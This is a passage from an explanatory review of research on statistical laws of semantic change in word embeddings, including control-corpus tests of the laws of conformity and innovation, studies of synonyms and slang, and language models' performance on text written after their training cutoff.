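where k is the average increase in log frequency for each unit of log polysemy. With b_d = 0.20, b_f = −0.30 and k = 1, the result is −0.10. Adding frequency to the equation brings the estimate back to +0.20.

The law of innovation therefore depends on how well the regression removes the effect of frequency. At a correlation of 0.8, frequency accounts for 64% of the variation in polysemy scores, and only the other 36% can provide evidence for b_d. The equation also assumes that the effect of frequency is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the relationship is curved, b_d can include some of the effect of frequency. In some collections the polysemy effect also curved at the highest scores, but this did not appear with skip-gram vectors.

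The law of conformity has a similar condition, which its usual short form, "frequent words change more slowly", leaves out. The coefficient b_f compares words with equal polysemy, but a more frequent word usually has a higher polysemy score too. If one word is ten times as frequent as another and its 1/C is three times as high, then with b_f = −0.30 and b_d = 0.53, frequency lowers y by 0.69 and polysemy raises it by 0.58, a net decrease of only 0.11. With a stronger frequency effect or a weaker polysemy effect, the frequent word would be clearly more stable.

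### Possible causes

Hamilton and colleagues suggest two explanations for the law of conformity. One is that people meet a rare word only occasionally, so they are more likely to misunderstand it and use it in a new way. Some of these mistakes may spread. Hamilton and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which chance alone changes how common a gene is.

The other explanation is social. Everyone knows how to use a common word, so a new use stands out, and listeners may be less willing to accept it. Speakers would then produce new uses of common words too, but other people would reject them. This would resemble purifying selection in biology, which removes harmful mutations from a population.

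One proposed explanation for the law of innovation is that words with many meanings tend to have more rare senses. If rare words are unstable, rare senses may be unstable for the same reasons. The law of innovation would then partly follow from the law of conformity, applied to senses instead of whole words.

Hamilton and colleagues did not test any of these explanations, and they say their results cannot confirm them. Learning errors and social pressure would both make b_f negative, so the regression can't distinguish between them. A test would need other evidence, such as how often learners misuse rare words or how listeners react to new uses of common ones.

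The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Linguists had long held that semantic change produces polysemy, as a word gains new senses and keeps the old ones. Hamilton and colleagues argue that polysemy may also help to cause change. In their regression, the polysemy score comes from the earlier decade and the displacement follows it, which fits this idea. But a word that has been changing for centuries may have gathered many senses and may still be changing for an unrelated reason. It would then have high polysemy and high displacement even if its polysemy did not cause the change.

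Another possibility is that polysemy affects the measurement more than the meaning. A word's single vector for a decade blends its senses, so the vector of *cast* will move if one decade's books contain more about theatre and the next decade's more about metalworking, even though readers in both decades would understand both senses. The vector of a word with only one sense would not move for this reason.

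## Testing the two laws on text in which no meaning changed

A word's displacement is almost never zero, even if its meaning stays the same, because each decade's text is only a sample of how people used the word. If this sampling noise is greater for rare words and for words with many meanings, a regression on displacement will produce both laws, whether or not meanings follow them. In 2017, Dubossarsky and colleagues therefore proposed testing the laws on a control corpus, which is text where no meaning can have changed. If a law is about semantic change, the effect should disappear in the control corpus, or at least become much weaker.

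### Two control corpora

For their real text, Dubossarsky and colleagues used five-word fragments of English fiction from Google Books. They drew 10 million fragments for each year from 1900 to 1999, so that years with many books would not dominate, and grouped them by decade.

They made a shuffled corpus by mixing all the fragments and dividing them into ten bins. Each bin held a decade's worth of text, drawn evenly from the whole century. Every bin therefore contained the farming and radio uses of *broadcast* in about the same proportions, so comparing two bins should show no change in meaning.

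For the other control corpus, Dubossarsky and colleagues took the 250 million fragments from 1999 and drew 30 random samples of 10 million each. Meanings can hardly change within a year, so any distance between a word's vectors in two of these samples is noise.

As a control should, the shuffled corpus showed lower average displacement than the real text, and the average was about the same for every pair of neighbouring bins. It was still clearly above zero, so displacement in real text must also contain noise. The noise can be a large part of the total. When Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues (2019) shuffled the sentences for 22 German words between two periods in *A Wind of Change*, the average score in a selection of their results fell only from 0.50 to 0.36.

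### Both laws in the shuffled text

In the samples from 1999, the correlation between a word's frequency and its displacement was −0.793 with SVD vectors, so frequent words seemed to change less even though no meanings had changed. Raw counts gave −0.915, and PPMI vectors gave only −0.295. Compressing the PPMI vectors with SVD strengthened the correlation, because the compression distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of frequent ones. Dubossarsky and colleagues report in a footnote that skip-gram gave similar results to SVD.

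They then compared neighbouring decades, again with SVD vectors. The correlation was almost the same in the real text (−0.748) as when the century of fiction was shuffled (−0.747).

Finally, they repeated the regression that Hamilton and colleagues had used, but with SVD and PPMI vectors. They standardised displacement, frequency and polysemy, so a coefficient of −0.91 for frequency means that a word one standard deviation higher in log frequency is 0.91 standard deviations lower in log displacement. In each cell of the table, the figure for the real text comes before the figure for the shuffled text.

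| Vectors | Predictors | Frequency coefficient | Polysemy coefficient | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | Frequency | −0.91 / −0.75 | | 67% / 56% |
| SVD | Frequency and polysemy | −1.22 / −1.12 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 68% / 60% |
| PPMI | Frequency | −0.29 / 0.06 | | 8% / 0% |
| PPMI | Frequency and polysemy | −0.69 / 0.53 | 0.49 / −0.52 | 9% / 4% |

With SVD vectors, most of both effects remains after shuffling. The polysemy coefficient falls only from 0.43 to 0.40. Adding polysemy to the equation raises the explained variance by one percentage point in the real text and four in the shuffled text, so polysemy seems to predict noise at least as well as it predicts change.

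With PPMI vectors, frequency alone explains 8% of the variance in the real text and none in the shuffled text, so the effect passes the test, but it is small. When the equation includes both frequency and polysemy, their coefficients have the signs that the two laws predict in the real text and the opposite signs in the shuffled text. Noise of the kind found in the shuffled text therefore can't explain the real pattern. Dubossarsky and colleagues do not discuss this reversal. It is weak evidence for the laws because frequency and polysemy overlap so much that their separate coefficients can vary widely, and because PPMI was the worst of the three methods at finding changed words in the 2016 tests.

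Subtracting the result for shuffled text from the result for real text gives only a rough estimate of the true effect, because the two results are percentages of different totals. Dubossarsky (2020) does this for frequency in *Doubt thy models*, a set of lecture slides, and gets 11% (67% minus 56%). The estimate also depends on the statistic used. Squaring the two correlations of about −0.75 gives 56% for both texts, which leaves no difference between them.

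### Why an unchanged word moves

Dubossarsky and colleagues also prove that displacement must contain noise. Suppose that x and y are the vectors of an unchanged word in two independent samples of text, each scaled to length 1. The squared distance between them is

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2(x · y) = 2 − 2(x · y)

The cosine distance between two vectors x and y of length 1 is 1 − x · y, so their squared Euclidean distance, 2 − 2(x · y), is twice the cosine distance.

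The squared distance also has a simple average. If two independent numbers come from the same distribution, their squared difference is on average twice the variance of that distribution. Adding this up over all entries of the vectors gives

average of |x − y|² = 2 × (Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + …)

where Var(x₁) is the amount by which the first entry varies from sample to sample. Combining the two results and dividing by 2 gives

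average cosine distance = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + …

The expected displacement of an unchanged word therefore equals its sampling variance. It is zero only if every sample produces the same vector. The result doesn't depend on how a program computes the vectors, as long as the two samples are independent.

For vectors of raw counts, a simple case shows how the noise depends on frequency and polysemy. Suppose a word has m possible neighbours, all equally likely, and occurs n times in each sample, with one neighbour recorded each time. Each neighbour then turns up n/m times on average, so the dot product of the two count vectors is about

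m × (n/m)² = n²/m

The squared length of each vector is a little larger, at about

n²/m + n(m − 1)/m

The extra term comes from chance. Some neighbours turn up more often than average and others less often, and these errors don't cancel when the formula squares the counts. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives a cosine of about n/(n + m − 1), and so

distance ≈ (m − 1)/(n + m − 1)

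The formula is easy to check for a word that occurs only once in each sample. The distance is 0 if the two neighbours are the same and 1 if they differ. They differ with probability (m − 1)/m, so this is also the expected distance, and the formula gives the same value for n = 1.

Now suppose that one word has 1,000 possible neighbours, and another has two unrelated meanings with 1,000 neighbours each, or 2,000 in total:

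| Occurrences in each sample | Distance with 1,000 neighbours | Distance with 2,000 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Both laws appear in this table, even though no word in it changed meaning. Down each column, more frequent words move less, as the law of conformity predicts. Across each row, where frequency is the same, words with more meanings move more, as the law of innovation predicts. At 50,000 occurrences, doubling the number of neighbours roughly doubles the distance.

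Even the power-law form of the laws appears in text in which no meaning changed. When n is much larger than m, the distance is close to m/n, a power law with an exponent of −1 for frequency and +1 for the number of neighbours. A power law in displacement is therefore not evidence that semantic change follows one.

Real words have a few very common neighbours and many rare ones. This makes them less noisy than the table suggests, as if m were smaller, but the pattern is the same. Dubossarsky and colleagues give general proofs for count vectors that the expected distance falls as a word becomes more frequent. They also show that it rises with the number of meanings if those meanings have mostly separate neighbours and are about equally common. Their proofs use an approximation that is poor for words with many different neighbours. The calculation above leads to the same two conclusions without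 that approximation.

Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Out*, also showed the effect of frequency by experiment. They divided shuffled modern American text into seven artificial periods and controlled how many sentences containing each of 356 words went into each period. These words gradually doubled in frequency, but their range of uses stayed the same. Their average displacement from one period to the next fell as they became more frequent. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of rare words with common ones, because the words were the same throughout.

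### Starting from the previous decade

Hamilton and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem in 2016. They warned that SVD makes frequent words look stable because their vectors are estimated from more text, so they chose skip-gram for their regression.

Skip-gram adjusts its vectors step by step from a starting point, which is normally random. Hamilton and colleagues instead started each decade from the previous decade's finished vectors. A word that hardly occurs in the new decade then receives few adjustments and stays near its old position, so rare words should no longer move a lot by chance. The researchers add that the bias might even be reversed, because a frequent word receives more adjustments and has more opportunity to move. The measured law of conformity would then be weaker than the true one.

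This reply is reasonable for frequency, because the proof about sampling variance assumes independent vectors, and a vector that starts from its predecessor is not independent of it. But the reply doesn't cover polysemy. If two words are equally frequent, training adjusts their vectors equally often, but the adjustments pull the vector of a word with many meanings in more directions than that of a word with one.

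Dubossarsky and colleagues expected skip-gram to have the same bias as SVD, because both methods in effect compress the same information about neighbouring words. Their skip-gram result for the 1999 samples supports this. However, they do not mention starting one sample's vectors from another's, and they ran the regressions for the two laws only with PPMI and SVD. They therefore showed that skip-gram can have the bias but did not test the procedure Hamilton and colleagues used.

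Later studies found that starting from earlier vectors has its own problems. Schlechtweg and colleagues tested methods against human ratings of change for their 22 German words. Skip-gram vectors that were trained separately and then aligned had an average correlation of 0.72 with the human ranking. Vectors that started from the earlier period averaged −0.017, which is no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that frequent words drifted further from their starting point simply because they received more adjustments. *Room to Glo*, another comparison of methods, also favours separately trained vectors for long periods.

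Kaiser, Schlechtweg and colleagues (2020), in *IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, looked for the cause. As they increased the number of entries in each vector, the scores followed frequency more closely and human judgements less. When they altered the texts so that every test word occurred exactly 200 times, the frequency bias disappeared. More passes through the text also reduced it. With well-chosen settings, the method did slightly better than separate training with alignment, with an average correlation of 0.58 against 0.56 over four languages. Hamilton and colleagues used 300 entries, which was usually too many in these tests, although it worked best for Swedish, the largest collection.

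If frequent words drift further for technical reasons, this drift can't have produced the law of conformity and would have hidden part of it. But it is unclear which bias was stronger in the 2016 study. With enough text and training, vectors probably lose most of their connection to the starting point, and the ordinary noise of rare words returns. A direct test would be to run the same procedure on shuffled text, which none of these studies did. So the reply weakens the objection to the law of conformity but doesn't remove it.

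### A retest with averaged vectors

The strongest evidence for the law of conformity comes from Lucas Rettenmeier's master's thesis, *Word Embeddings*. Skip-gram training involves random choices, such as the starting vectors and the order of the texts, so two runs on the same text give different results. Rettenmeier reduced this noise by training 32 times on each decade of COHA, aligning the results and averaging them. He made a control corpus by pooling the texts of all 20 decades and dividing them at random into 20 batches.

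He used three kinds of vectors: word2vec (skip-gram); GloVe, which works from a table of counts; and fastText, which builds a word's vector from sequences of its letters. He kept only words that occurred at least 500 times in both periods compared. The table shows how much of the variance in displacement was explained by frequency, first for the real decades and then for the random batches.

| Vectors | Single runs | Average of 32 runs |
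|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 30% / 7% | 31% / 0% |
| GloVe | 61% / 45% | 62% / 25% |
| fastText | 20% / 11% | 35% / 8% |

For word2vec, averaging removed the frequency effect from the random batches, where the coefficient went from −0.26 to +0.02, but not from the real decades, where it stayed close to −0.58. If the effect in the real decades were only noise from training, averaging should have shrunk it too.

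Rettenmeier concludes that the law of conformity holds, at least for American English since 1800. He contrasts his gaps of 27 to 37 percentage points with a gap of 8 points in the 2017 study. The 8 points are for frequency and polysemy together, so the proper comparison is with 11 points, but his gaps are still much larger.

The size of the frequency effect also depends on the type of vector. In the random batches, GloVe has a large effect, much as SVD did in shuffled fiction, while word2vec has a small one even in single runs. This suggests that Hamilton and colleagues were right to prefer skip-gram, but it is harder to reconcile with the skip-gram result from the 1999 samples. The two studies used different texts and selected words differently, and either difference could be the reason.

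Averaging the 32 runs can't remove the noise that arises when a decade's texts happen to be unrepresentative of how a word was used, because every run uses the same texts. The word2vec result suggests that this remaining noise depended little on frequency among words with at least 500 occurrences, but rarer words may behave differently.

### What remains of the two laws

Shuffling the text can make the noise look larger than it is. A word that changed meaning has mostly one sense in early text and another in late text, but shuffling puts both senses in every bin, which makes the word's vector noisier. If rare words did change more, their vectors would also tend to be noisier after shuffling, so part of a true law would show up in the control.

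Schlechtweg and colleagues found a possible case of this. They compared 22 words in general German and in cooking texts, where *Form*, for example, usually means a baking tin rather than a shape. Their method's ranking had a correlation of 0.767 with human judgements before shuffling and 0.763 afterwards, although shuffling should have destroyed most of the agreement. Cutting all the words to about the same frequency lowered it only to 0.576. They suggest that mixed senses may explain some of the remainder. Samples from a single year avoid this problem, but the frequency effect was strong there too, so mixed senses can't account for all of it.

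The gap between real and shuffled text can also overstate semantic change. Shuffling removes every difference between decades, including changes in topics, style and the mix of books. For example, the contexts of *male* changed although its meaning did not, and shuffling would remove that change too. If rare words depend more on passing topics than common words do, some of the effect Rettenmeier found could come from changes in topic rather than meaning.

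Part of the effect described by the law of conformity remains, but its size is uncertain. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that frequency probably plays a small role in semantic change. They find a small effect more believable because technology, politics and social life also change what words mean, and a large effect of frequency would leave too little for them to explain. The averaged word2vec vectors suggest a larger role, but only for one language and one collection. In either case, the 48% to 88% of variance that Hamilton and colleagues attributed to frequency and polysemy overestimates how much these two factors influence meaning.

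The law of innovation has less support. With SVD vectors, its coefficient was only 0.03 higher in real text than in shuffled text, and Rettenmeier left polysemy out of his retest. The reversed signs with PPMI vectors are a reason not to rule out a small effect, but these tests do not show that words with more meanings change faster.

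## Other proposed regularities and later evidence

Researchers have proposed further laws about synonyms, the pace of change and typical members of a category. They have also looked for the laws of conformity and innovation in political speeches, tweets and slang. Only one of these studies, a 2017 retest of the law about typical members, used a control corpus, so noise or changes in topic could explain part of what the others found.

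### Typical members of a category

In 2015, Haim Dubossarsky and three co-authors proposed that words with more typical meanings change less, an idea now known as the law of prototypicality. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a parrot. To measure typicality, a program sorts the vocabulary into groups of words with similar vectors and averages each group's vectors to find its centre. A word counts as more typical the closer it is to the centre of its group.

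For the retest, Dubossarsky and colleagues put frequency and distance from the centre into one regression covering the whole twentieth century. (Their table labels distance "polysemy", apparently by mistake.) With SVD vectors, the coefficient for distance was 0.22 in real fiction and 0.21 in shuffled fiction. Both coefficients are positive, so less typical words moved more, as the law predicts, but the effect was almost as strong in the shuffled text, where no meaning had changed. With PPMI vectors, the coefficient was 0.12 in the real text and 0.02 in the shuffled text. Shuffling removed most of this effect, as expected if it reflects real change in meaning, but frequency and typicality together explained only 2% of the variance.

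Noise can produce the pattern this law describes, because an imprecise vector tends to lie further from the centre of its group and to move more between samples. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that some effect remains but is far smaller than the original study suggested.

### A steady decline in similarity

Eger and Mehler (2017), in *On the Linearity of Semantic Change*, proposed that a word's similarity to its earlier self falls in a straight line over time. They divided American English texts from COHA by decade, a German newspaper (1994–2003) by year and Latin texts (400–1300) by century. They kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives that occurred at least 100 times in every period.

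They described each word by a list of its similarities to all the other words, because these lists can be compared directly without aligning the vectors of different periods. For each word, they then computed the similarity between every two periods and averaged the results for all pairs of periods equally far apart.

Averaged over all words, similarity fell almost linearly as the time between periods grew, and a straight line explained 92% to 99% of the variance, depending on the collection. Eger and Mehler had no control corpus, but sampling noise is a less likely explanation here than it is for the law of conformity. Noise lowers the similarity between any two periods by about the same amount whether they are 10 or 90 years apart, so noise alone would produce a flat line. The earliest American text is an exception, because COHA has only about 1 million words for the 1810s and the longest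 gaps all involve that decade, so noise could exaggerate the decline. But a straight line fits just as well from 1900 on, when the decades have similar amounts of text.

Changes of topic and style are harder to rule out because they also build up over time. The slopes seem to be per period, which would mean that similarity fell about three times as much in one year of the German newspaper as in one century of Latin. This suggests an effect of rapidly changing news topics, since the German language did not change that fast.

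Haider and Eger (2019), in *Semantic Change and Emerging Tropes In a Large Corpus*, found a roughly linear decline in about 74,000 German poems from 1575 to 1936, again without a control corpus. Only 472 words were common enough to include. The more frequent half changed more than the rarer half, contrary to the law of conformity. Haider and Eger warn that their method may have caused this, because it gives a word nearly the same vector in every period when there is little text to learn from.

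The decline may also slow down over longer gaps. In *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change*, Cain and Ryskin (2025) used the vectors of Hamilton and colleagues to measure how similar about 6,900 words were to one another in different decades. The pattern of similarities in the 1990s correlated at 0.72 with that of the 1980s, 0.57 with that of the 1940s and 0.50 with that of the 1900s. The correlation fell by 0.15 between the 1980s and the 1940s, but by only 0.07 between the 1940s and the 1900s, which are also forty years apart.

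### Synonyms

The law of differentiation, which the French linguist Michel Bréal described in 1897, holds that synonyms never last long, because either their meanings diverge or one of the words disappears. For example, *broadcast* and *spread* were once synonyms in farming, but only *broadcast* came to be used for radio. The competing law of parallel change holds that synonyms tend to change together. In 1921, Gustaf Stern described how *swiftly* and its synonyms all went from meaning "rapidly" to meaning "immediately".

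Yang Xu and Charles Kemp tested the two laws by computer in 2015, on English from the 1890s to the 1990s. They matched each pair of synonyms with a control pair of words that were even closer in use in the 1890s. They counted the synonyms as having diverged if those words were further apart than the control pair by the 1990s. About 60% of the synonym pairs had not diverged, so Xu and Kemp favoured parallel change.

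Liétard, Keller and Denis (2023), in *A Tale of Two Laws of Semantic Change*, object that Xu and Kemp included only pairs in which both words had changed, which leaves out cases like *spread* and *broadcast*. Xu and Kemp also did not check their results against any record of which words were still synonyms. Liétard and colleagues took 5,685 pairs from an 1896 book of synonyms and looked them up in WordNet, which dates from around the 1990s. Only 15.1% still shared a sense. In many other pairs, one word now had a broader meaning that included the other's, as *seat* includes *bench*. Even if these count as synonyms, about 55% of the noun and verb pairs had diverged.

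This result depends on the two reference works defining synonyms in the same way, which Liétard and colleagues assume. A book for writers may list looser matches than WordNet does. Looking up pairs from another 1990s thesaurus in WordNet would help test this. If many of those pairs were missing too, the low survival rate would partly reflect WordNet's strictness. The 15.1% also includes pairs in which neither word changed, so it does not measure parallel change.

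### Conformity and innovation in other settings

In *Words are Malleable* (2017), Azarbonyad, Arkut and colleagues tested whether the two laws also describe differences between groups of speakers. They trained separate skip-gram vectors on Labour and Conservative speeches from the Thatcher years and used three measures to score how differently the parties used each word. The table shows how these scores correlate with three properties of the word.

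| Score | Frequency | Number of senses | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | −0.63 | 0.11 | −0.31 |
| Neighbours | −0.42 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Combined | −0.51 | 0.22 | −0.39 |

Azarbonyad and colleagues conclude that the law of conformity holds strongly between parties but the law of innovation does not. They also propose a new law, that concrete words such as *lettuce* differ less than abstract ones such as *democracy*.

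The mapping score, which has the strongest correlation with frequency, converts a word's Labour vector to the Conservative system and back, then compares the result with the original. It also does the same in the other direction. This measures how well the conversion preserves a vector, instead of comparing the two parties' vectors with each other as it should, and the researchers had fitted the conversion to 813 mostly very frequent words. The neighbours score does compare the parties, so its correlation of −0.42 is better evidence. However, rare words would have noisier neighbours even if the parties used them identically. Comparing two random halves of one party's speeches would have shown how much noisier.

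The weak result for polysemy is not a fair test of the law of innovation, because these simple correlations do not control for frequency, which probably hides part of any effect of polysemy. Noise, however, would make the correlation look larger.

Some differences between the parties also come from the topics they discussed. *Space* scored high because Conservatives talked about space technology and Labour members about living space, though both parties surely understood both senses.

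Guo, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2021), in *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language*, compared word meanings in about 69 million tweets from April to June 2020 that had COVID-19 hashtags to vectors trained on general tweets from before 2017. Words frequent in the older tweets were more stable, as the law of conformity predicts, but words frequent in the COVID-19 tweets were less stable. Guo and colleagues propose the second pattern as a new law for major events.

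The first result is partly circular, because they relied on the law of conformity when they chose the 1,000 most frequent words as fixed points for the alignment. They reply that the trend extends far beyond those words. The stability score has a more serious problem. They describe it as based on rotating each word's vector into the other space and back, but the best rotation back exactly undoes the best rotation out, so their formula would give every word a stability of 1. The scores they report centre around 0, so they must have calculated something else.

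The new law is still plausible as a claim about the contexts in which words appear, since every tweet in the newer collection was about the pandemic. The word *racism* moved away from *sexism* and towards *sinophobia* (hostility to China or Chinese people), but it still meant racism. A suitable control would compare older tweets on a single topic with older tweets in general.

### Slang and the search for causes

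Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022), in *Slangvolution*, used contextual embeddings and tried to separate causes from correlations. They scored 80 slang words and 81 standard words by the average pairwise distance between each word's embeddings in tweets from 2010 and from 2020. The standard words changed more, averaging 0.65 against 0.56 for slang. *Duckface*, a pose for photographs, went out of fashion but kept its meaning and scored 0.39, while *inclusive* gained a new use and scored 0.77.

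Keidar and colleagues then applied a causal discovery algorithm to these scores and to each word's frequency, number of senses, part of speech and type (slang or standard). The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables look unrelated, either on their own or after it accounts for other variables. In the resulting graph, word type affected semantic change directly, but there was no path to semantic change from frequency, number of senses or part of speech. Words with more senses tended to change more, but this relationship disappeared once the algorithm accounted for word type.

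The study had no control corpus, but Keidar and colleagues collected between 200 and 500 tweets per word for each year, however common the word was, so the scores for rare words were not much noisier than those for common words. They found no frequency effect under these conditions, which fits the view that much of the original effect was noise.

However, this is weak evidence that the effect is zero. With 161 words, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the algorithm could easily miss a small effect. The algorithm also assumes that effects do not cancel out. If both laws hold, the effects of frequency and polysemy could partly cancel, and the algorithm might then remove a link that should be there.

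The scores are also doubtful. The highest went to *anticlockwise*, whose meaning has hardly changed. *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation* describes a similar problem with *schizophrenia*, whose APD-based score rose over four decades even though the shares of its psychiatric, split-personality and metaphorical senses stayed stable.

### Change within a speaker's lifetime

A language could change because younger speakers replace older ones as they die, or because people of all ages change how they speak. Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, compared these possibilities in 7.9 million speeches from the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. For each use of a word, they hid the word and had the language model BERT suggest replacements. They then grouped the replacements into senses. For *headed*, one group included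 *led* and *directed*, and another included *going* and *moving*.

They kept 163 senses of 81 words that had clearly become more or less common. Leaving aside differences between individual speakers, they modelled the probability of each sense as

p(sense) = f(year − α × age)

where f is a smooth curve that can take any shape. If α is 0, speakers of all ages change together. If α is 1, only the year minus the speaker's age matters, which is the year of birth, so people keep the usage of their generation for life.

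The average α was 0.13, so a speaker 20 years older than another is only about 2.6 years behind (0.13 × 20). For most senses the lag was below eight years, and in a few cases older speakers led the change, as with the use of *satellite* for a country under another's control.

Kamath and colleagues did not use a control corpus, but random errors in sorting the senses are unlikely to make speakers of different ages change almost together. A more likely complication is that members of Congress debate the same subjects at the same time. As Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, this can make a sense more common in everyone's speeches even if they all already knew it. The speakers were all at least 25, so the study leaves out teenagers, who start many changes in language.

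Cain and Ryskin tested understanding more directly by asking 730 adults aged 18–33 and 654 aged 63–92 to rate how closely pairs of words were related. For words whose meanings had changed a lot between the 1950s and the 1990s, people rated the neighbours from the 1990s as more closely related than those from the 1950s. The older group showed little sign of keeping the older meanings. Adults thus seem to keep up with changes in meaning, which a language model with fixed parameters cannot do.

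The ratings also cast doubt on the displacement scores that Cain and Ryskin used to choose their words. The modern neighbours of the "changed" words had an average rating of only 1.15 on the scale of their statistical model, compared with 4.33 for those of the stable words. The "changed" words were also much rarer, so many may have had imprecise vectors rather than new meanings.

### Predicting what a single word will do

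A law can describe the average behaviour of thousands of words well but be of little use for predicting any one of them. In Rettenmeier's retest of the law of conformity with averaged word2vec vectors, frequency explained 31% of the variance in displacement, a correlation of about −0.56. If the logarithms of frequency and displacement follow bell curves, the more frequent of two randomly chosen words will move less in about 69% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing a word's frequency reduces the typical error in guessing its displacement by only 17%, since √(1 − 0.31) = 0.83.

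The linear law seems more promising. Eger and Mehler found that a straight line typically explained about 85% of the variance for a single word, and rarely less than 75%. But a straight line can fit almost as well when a word changes suddenly. Suppose a word has one meaning from the 1900s to the 1940s and another from the 1950s to the 1990s, and that its similarity between two decades is 0.9 if it has the same meaning in both and 0.5 if it does not.

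| Years between decades | Pairs of decades on either side of the change | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 9 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 2 of 8 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 3 of 7 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 4 of 6 | 0.63 |
| 50 to 90 | all | 0.50 |

A straight line explains 82% of the variance in these averages, even though the word changed only once. A good fit therefore can't show whether a word changed gradually or suddenly, or when it will change next.

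Eger and Mehler themselves warn that particular words can change abruptly. In their data, *axis* differed most between the 1900s and the 1940s, probably because of the wartime alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan. If the word's similarity between decades had fallen steadily with time, the largest difference would have been between the first and last decades. *Web* differed most between the 1940s and the 2000s, after the internet spread. Nobody could have predicted that spread from how often people wrote about webs in the 1940s.

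They also tried to forecast each word's vector in the final decade from the earlier vectors of its neighbours. Their best forecast had 18% less error than a forecast that assumed the vector would not change. Part of this gain may come from averaging, since a combination of 20 neighbours' vectors is less noisy than the word's own vector.

Liétard and colleagues' best method for predicting whether a pair of synonyms will stay synonyms had a balanced accuracy just above 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for pairs that stayed synonyms and pairs that did not. If both rates are 60% and 15 of 100 pairs stay synonyms, the method correctly predicts this for 9 of the 15 but also wrongly predicts it for 34 of the other 85. Only about one in five of the pairs it predicts will stay synonyms would do so.

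## How language models perform on text written after their training data

Temporal misalignment means that a model's training text and the text it works on come from different periods. Researchers measure its effect by perplexity and by performance on tasks such as classifying tweets or answering questions.

### Same test text, different training periods

A model's perplexity may rise on text from the months after its cutoff because the model is out of date, or because those months' texts are harder to predict, such as when the documents are longer. To separate these causes, *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) compared two models on the same text.

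The older model was trained on documents published up to September 2017. The control model was trained on the same amount of text, selected by working backwards from the end of 2019. Both models had 287 million parameters and were tested on 24,000 other documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019. If one month's documents are harder to predict, they are harder for both models, so the difference in performance reflects the models' training periods.

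| Test text | Perplexity, control model | Perplexity, older model | Increase | Control's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% | 35% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% | 15% |

In all three collections, the gap between the models widened over the two years. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger increases to the control model having more training text from the test period (last column). The 16% is therefore not a general rate at which news language ages. The control model was also trained on articles published after the ones it had to predict, presumably often about the same events. No model in real use has that advantage when an article first appears, so the comparison probably overstates what a fresh model would gain in practice.

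Higher perplexity does not harm every task, but models whose training text ended earlier were substantially less accurate at answering questions about who held a government post in 2019. Lazaridou and colleagues wrote 438 of these questions and put them to models whose training text ended in different years from 2012 on. The models had to answer from memory, a format called "closed-book".

In a reading test, by contrast, the models received a news article along with each question. Two models, one trained on text up to the end of 2008 and the other up to the end of 2009, answered 10,000 questions about articles from 2009. Both had an F1 score of 0.47. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. The older model was only a year behind, compared with up to seven years in the closed-book test, so a longer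 gap might have made a difference.

Newer models show a similar contrast. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) asked them about German laws that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. Until the end of 2024, for example, a tenant objecting to the termination of a lease had to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since January 2025, an email has been enough. A model whose training data contains only the old rule will wrongly treat an emailed objection as invalid.

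Without sources, the models did badly on such questions. They did much better when a retrieval system supplied the version of the law in force on the date of the case. Ordinary web search helped less reliably, and on older cases it tended to make the models apply the current law instead of the one that governed the case. An AI agent that has to apply an agreement as it stood on the day of signing could make the same mistake.

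### Points lost per year

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on eight tasks. They started with GPT-2, a language model that had already had general training (pretraining) on a large text collection. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples of the task, such as tweets marked with the author's political party. Each model's examples came from a single period, and they used about the same number for every period.

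To summarise the results, they defined a temporal degradation score. Let S(s → t) be the score of a model fine-tuned on examples from year s and tested on text from year t. For each pair of years, they computed

D(s → t) = −[S(s → t) − S(t → t)] × sign(s − t)

where sign(s − t) is −1 if the training year is earlier than the test year, +1 if it is later and 0 if they are the same. Suppose that five models have the following scores on tweets from 2018:

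| Year of fine-tuning examples | Score on 2018 tweets | Difference from the 2018 model | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70 | −10 | −10 |
| 2017 | 76 | −4 | −4 |
| 2018 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 77 | −3 | +3 |
| 2020 | 72 | −8 | +8 |

The degradation score for 2018 is the slope of the straight line that best fits D. With the years counted from 2018, as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the slope is

(20 + 4 + 0 + 3 + 16) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 43/10 = 4.3

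so a model loses about 4.3 points for each year between its examples and the test. A line through the plain differences would have a slope of only 0.5, because the losses on the two sides of 2018 almost cancel out. The change of sign prevents this. The final score is the average of the slopes for all the test years.

If newer examples were simply better, whatever the year of the test, the slope would be too high for late test years and too low for early ones. Averaging would also roughly cancel these errors. However, the score mixes two kinds of loss. In the example, models lose 5 points a year when their training examples are older than the test, and 4 when they are newer. Only the first figure matters to someone who keeps using an ageing model.

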